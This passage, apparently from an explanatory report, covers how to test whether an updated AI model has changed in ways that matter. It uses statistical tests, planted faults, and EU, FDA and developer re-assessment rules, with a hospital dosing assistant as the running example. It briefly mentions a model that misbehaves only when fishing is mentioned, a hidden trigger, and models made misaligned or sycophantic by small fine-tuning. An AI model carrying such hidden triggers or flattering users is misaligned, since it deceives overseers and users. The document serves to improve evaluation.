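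A hospital could define "unsafe dose advice" in the same way. Its template might be "the reply gives a *patient* a dose of a *drug* with an *error*". With four kinds of patient, ten drugs and five kinds of error, the template describes 200 possible failures. The hospital can then decide that a tenfold overdose needs its own result but an unnecessary decimal place doesn't. Graders may interpret a broad definition such as "bad advice" differently, but a narrow one such as "more than ten times the correct dose" excludes a ninefold overdose that could be just as harmful.

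Agarwal and colleagues tested whether language models can write such definitions. For each of two concepts, an expert used a 1-to-5 scale to score AI-written definitions and definitions the researchers had adapted from published work. The most elaborate AI method scored 3 and 4 for granularity, while the adapted definitions scored 1 both times, but that method also scored 1 for clarity on both concepts. This evidence is limited because each concept had only one expert, and both experts were co-authors. It suggests that a model can help list distinctions, but people still have to define them clearly enough for graders to apply.

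The researchers also measured how well labels from one definition predict labels from another. If one definition separates hostile slurs from reclaimed ones (those a group has adopted for itself) and another labels both as profanity, nobody can recover the distinction from the second set of labels. An evaluator can use this comparison to check whether a simpler marking scheme keeps the important distinctions.

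Planted variants show whether the finished suite detects those distinctions. TinyChange used altered models to compare general methods of detecting change, but an evaluator with a particular decision to make should plant the changes that matter to that decision. Suppose the hospital's suite contains 100 dose questions and raises an alarm if any answer has a tenfold error. Assume that the healthy assistant never makes such errors and that answers are independent. A variant that makes them at rate $r$ then triggers the alarm with probability $1-(1-r)^{100}$. The table compares this check with software that raises an alarm at any change in wording.

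| Planted variant | Should count as | Alarm from wording comparison | Alarm from dose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system after a restart | Same | Often | Never |
| "500 mg" becomes "0.5 g" | Same | Always | Never |
| Tenfold error in 1% of doses | Different | Nearly always | 63% |
| Tenfold error in 2% of doses | Different | Nearly always | 87% |
| Tenfold error in 5% of doses | Different | Nearly always | 99% |

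Only the dose check separates the two kinds of change, and the smallest error rate it detects with 80% probability is 1.6%. If the hospital has to detect an error rate of 0.5% with the same probability, it needs about 320 dose questions.

Repeated runs on unchanged copies are as important as runs on faulty ones. If 60 independent runs on the unchanged system produce no alarm, the hospital can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below about 5%. With only three such runs, that upper limit would be about 63%.

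Planted variants contain only the faults someone thought to plant, so a suite could catch every planted dose error and still miss a model that misbehaves only when a user mentions fishing. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recreating faults from past incidents, such as the Claude Code bug that kept clearing old reasoning. They can also have one team write the suite and another plant the variants, so that the questions don't simply match the planted faults.

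### Testing whether two models are close enough

Developers often want to show that an update has changed nothing important. Finding no statistically significant difference between the old and new versions isn't enough, because a small test can miss even a large difference.

In an equivalence test, the evaluator chooses a margin $m$ and starts by assuming that the true difference $\delta$ is at least that large in one direction or the other, whereas a standard significance test starts by assuming no difference. To establish equivalence, the evaluator must reject both $\delta \leq -m$ and $\delta \geq m$. With a 5% risk of error in each one-sided test, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

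The margin should be based on the decision the evaluation will inform. Suppose nurses ask the assistant 20,000 questions a year, a wrong answer costs $50 on average to correct, and an update would save $10,000 a year in running costs. A one-point loss of accuracy would cause 200 more wrong answers a year, and correcting them would cost the full $10,000. The hospital should therefore install the update only if it lowers accuracy by less than one point.

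If the two versions answer the same items and their results differ on a share $d$ of them, the number of items needed when the true difference is zero is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,d}{m^2}.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk in each one-sided test. The 1.282 limits the chance of missing equivalence to 10% on each side, which leaves an 80% chance of passing both tests. With results that differ on 6% of items and a margin of one point,

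$$N \approx \frac{8.57 \times 0.06}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}100.$$

The standard error of the measured gap is then about 0.34 points, so the two versions pass if their scores differ by less than about 0.44 points. A small real difference makes the test much harder to pass. If the new version is truly half a point worse, the evaluation needs about 14,800 items to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin.

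The following invented results all assume that 6% of items flip. The last column uses the ordinary 5% significance test.

| Shared items | Measured drop in points | 90% interval | Shown to be within one point? | Significantly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0 | −2.8 to 2.8 | No | No |
| 5,140 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 5,140 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 30,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

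With 200 items, the scores are identical, but the evidence does not rule out a drop of more than two points. With 30,000 items, the evaluator can be confident both that the new version is worse and that the loss is too small to matter. An evaluator who relied only on an ordinary significance test would have found the 200-item result reassuring and seen the 30,000-item result as a problem.

If only a decline matters, as in the hospital's decision, the evaluator can drop the upper limit on improvement and test only whether the new version is less than one point worse. This is a non-inferiority test, and it needs about 3,700 items instead of 5,100.

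With enough questions, assistants A and B from the earlier example would pass an equivalence test on the average score, so the hospital has to run a separate test on the dose questions, with its own margin.

### Rules for assessing a changed model again

Regulators and developers have to decide when a changed model needs a new assessment. Their rules describe models at different levels, such as the computing power used in training, capabilities or intended use.

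The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission acknowledges that most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. Companies above it only have to document their changes and the new training data, unless the modified model poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they guide enforcement, which began on August 2, 2026.

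The Commission uses the one-third criterion as a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training compute is easy to calculate before anyone runs a test, and the result doesn't depend on an evaluator's choice of questions. But it is a poor measure of changes in behaviour. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. The animal-breeding dataset that misaligned several models had about 1,000 examples. At 500 tokens each, one pass through them uses a ten-millionth of the threshold.

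This rule doesn't apply to the original developer's changes. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects providers of the most advanced models to keep assessing their risks throughout it. An update can therefore require a new risk assessment even if the model is legally the same.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary set of rules that offers one way to comply. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model, unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable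 efforts.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a model counts as similarly safe if it resembles a model that already complies, for example in its architecture, and performs comparably on benchmarks. Developers also don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar protections to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little further work to do on the two smaller models.

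This is reasonable for risks that depend mainly on what a model can do, because a smaller model from the same family is usually less capable. It is less reliable for risks that depend on how a model tends to behave. For example, the fish-recipe model from Dubiński and colleagues could have passed a comparison on truthfulness alone. A claim of comparable performance is also a claim of equivalence. The Code allows a negligible margin of error but doesn't give a number, so companies have to choose and justify their own.

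The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

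The FDA's approach is similar to the procedure above, because the manufacturer has to specify the acceptable changes and the tests for them before making any changes. But if those tests measure only average accuracy, an update could move errors from minor questions to dangerous ones and still pass. The manufacturer also has to know that a change has occurred. If the device relies on another company's model, an unannounced update to that model could alter the device without triggering the agreed tests.

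Developers of the most advanced models also have their own safety frameworks, which mainly address severe harms such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. The policy also called for an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

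OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models, smaller updates with unexpectedly large capability gains, and major changes in how the company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. In its original framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its September 2025 framework calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

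| Rule | Level of description | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on modified models | Training compute | Harmful fine-tuning on a small dataset |
| EU Code on similarly safe models | Benchmark results and known characteristics | Misbehaviour that the benchmarks don't trigger |
| FDA change control plans | Intended use and agreed tests | A silent update by the supplier of the underlying model |
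| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Capability and elapsed time | A new harmful tendency without a gain in capability |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Capability and conditions of deployment | A minor update that makes a model more sycophantic |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Capability | A new system prompt that changes behaviour but not ability |

Each developer has safeguards beyond these rules, so it would be unfair to judge the rules alone. OpenAI ran several other checks on the sycophantic GPT-4o, and a framework for catastrophic risks need not cover flattery. But the table shows why passing under one rule can't substitute for passing under another. A capability trigger helps determine whether a model could now assist with a weapon, but is of little use for detecting whether a model with unchanged abilities has become more willing to assist.

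A trigger that is easy to apply is most useful when it errs towards more testing, as a monitor for small changes does. The one-third criterion errs towards less testing, because it leaves out nearly all fine-tuning. This limits the burden on small companies, as the Commission intended, but it also means that falling below the threshold isn't evidence that a company's modified model is safe.

### The costs of finer evaluation

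Finer evaluation requires more items and produces more false alarms. If an evaluator tests 14 subjects separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{14}$, or 51%. Running these tests every week would produce about 36 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may start to ignore real ones too.

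The evaluator can use a stricter threshold for each subject, but this requires more data. A standard correction keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by 14, the number of subjects. This raises the number of items needed per subject by about 80%. If the two model states' results differ on 6% of items, the evaluator needs about 4,700 items for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in the overall score. For the same chance of detecting a one-point change in any given subject, with the correction, the evaluator needs about 118,000 items across all 14.

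Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. Requiring an update to pass in every subject makes a harmless update likely to fail, though it doesn't increase the risk of wrongly approving an update. If each subject's test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless update and the results are independent, the update passes all 14 only 4% of the time.

Because of these drawbacks, it is better to choose a few categories in advance. The hospital may need separate results for doses, drug interactions and emergencies, while the overall score is enough for everything else. The hospital can still look through the other categories for surprises, but it should confirm anything it finds there with new questions, because the largest of many differences is often partly due to chance.

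An average works well when errors are common and cost about the same. It works badly when a rare error is far more harmful than the rest. If error type $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and causes harm $h_i$, the expected harm per answer is

$$H = \sum_i p_i h_i,$$

while the error rate is just $\sum_i p_i$, which gives every type the same weight.

Suppose an update to a hospital's AI assistant cuts its ordinary error rate from 2% to 1%. At 20,000 questions a year and $50 per error, this saves $10,000 a year. But the update also causes a fatal overdose once in a million answers. The hospital can expect 0.02 such deaths a year, and if it counts each as a loss of $10 million, the expected cost is $200,000 a year. The update therefore improves accuracy by almost exactly one percentage point but increases the hospital's expected losses by $190,000 a year.

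The hospital could not realistically rule out this danger with random questions, because by the rule of three it would need about three million of them. The evaluator may find the fault sooner by asking about high-risk drugs and unusual patients, but only after guessing roughly where it is. For harms this severe, the hospital should also avoid relying on an exact probability, since a small error in the estimate would change the decision.

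It is often better to change the decision so that it no longer depends on such a rare difference. For example, separate software could block any recommended dose that exceeds the drug's maximum. If this stopped 99% of the overdoses, their expected cost would fall to $2,000 a year, and the update would be worth installing. The hospital would still need to test the blocking software, but a program that compares two numbers can be simple enough to test completely.
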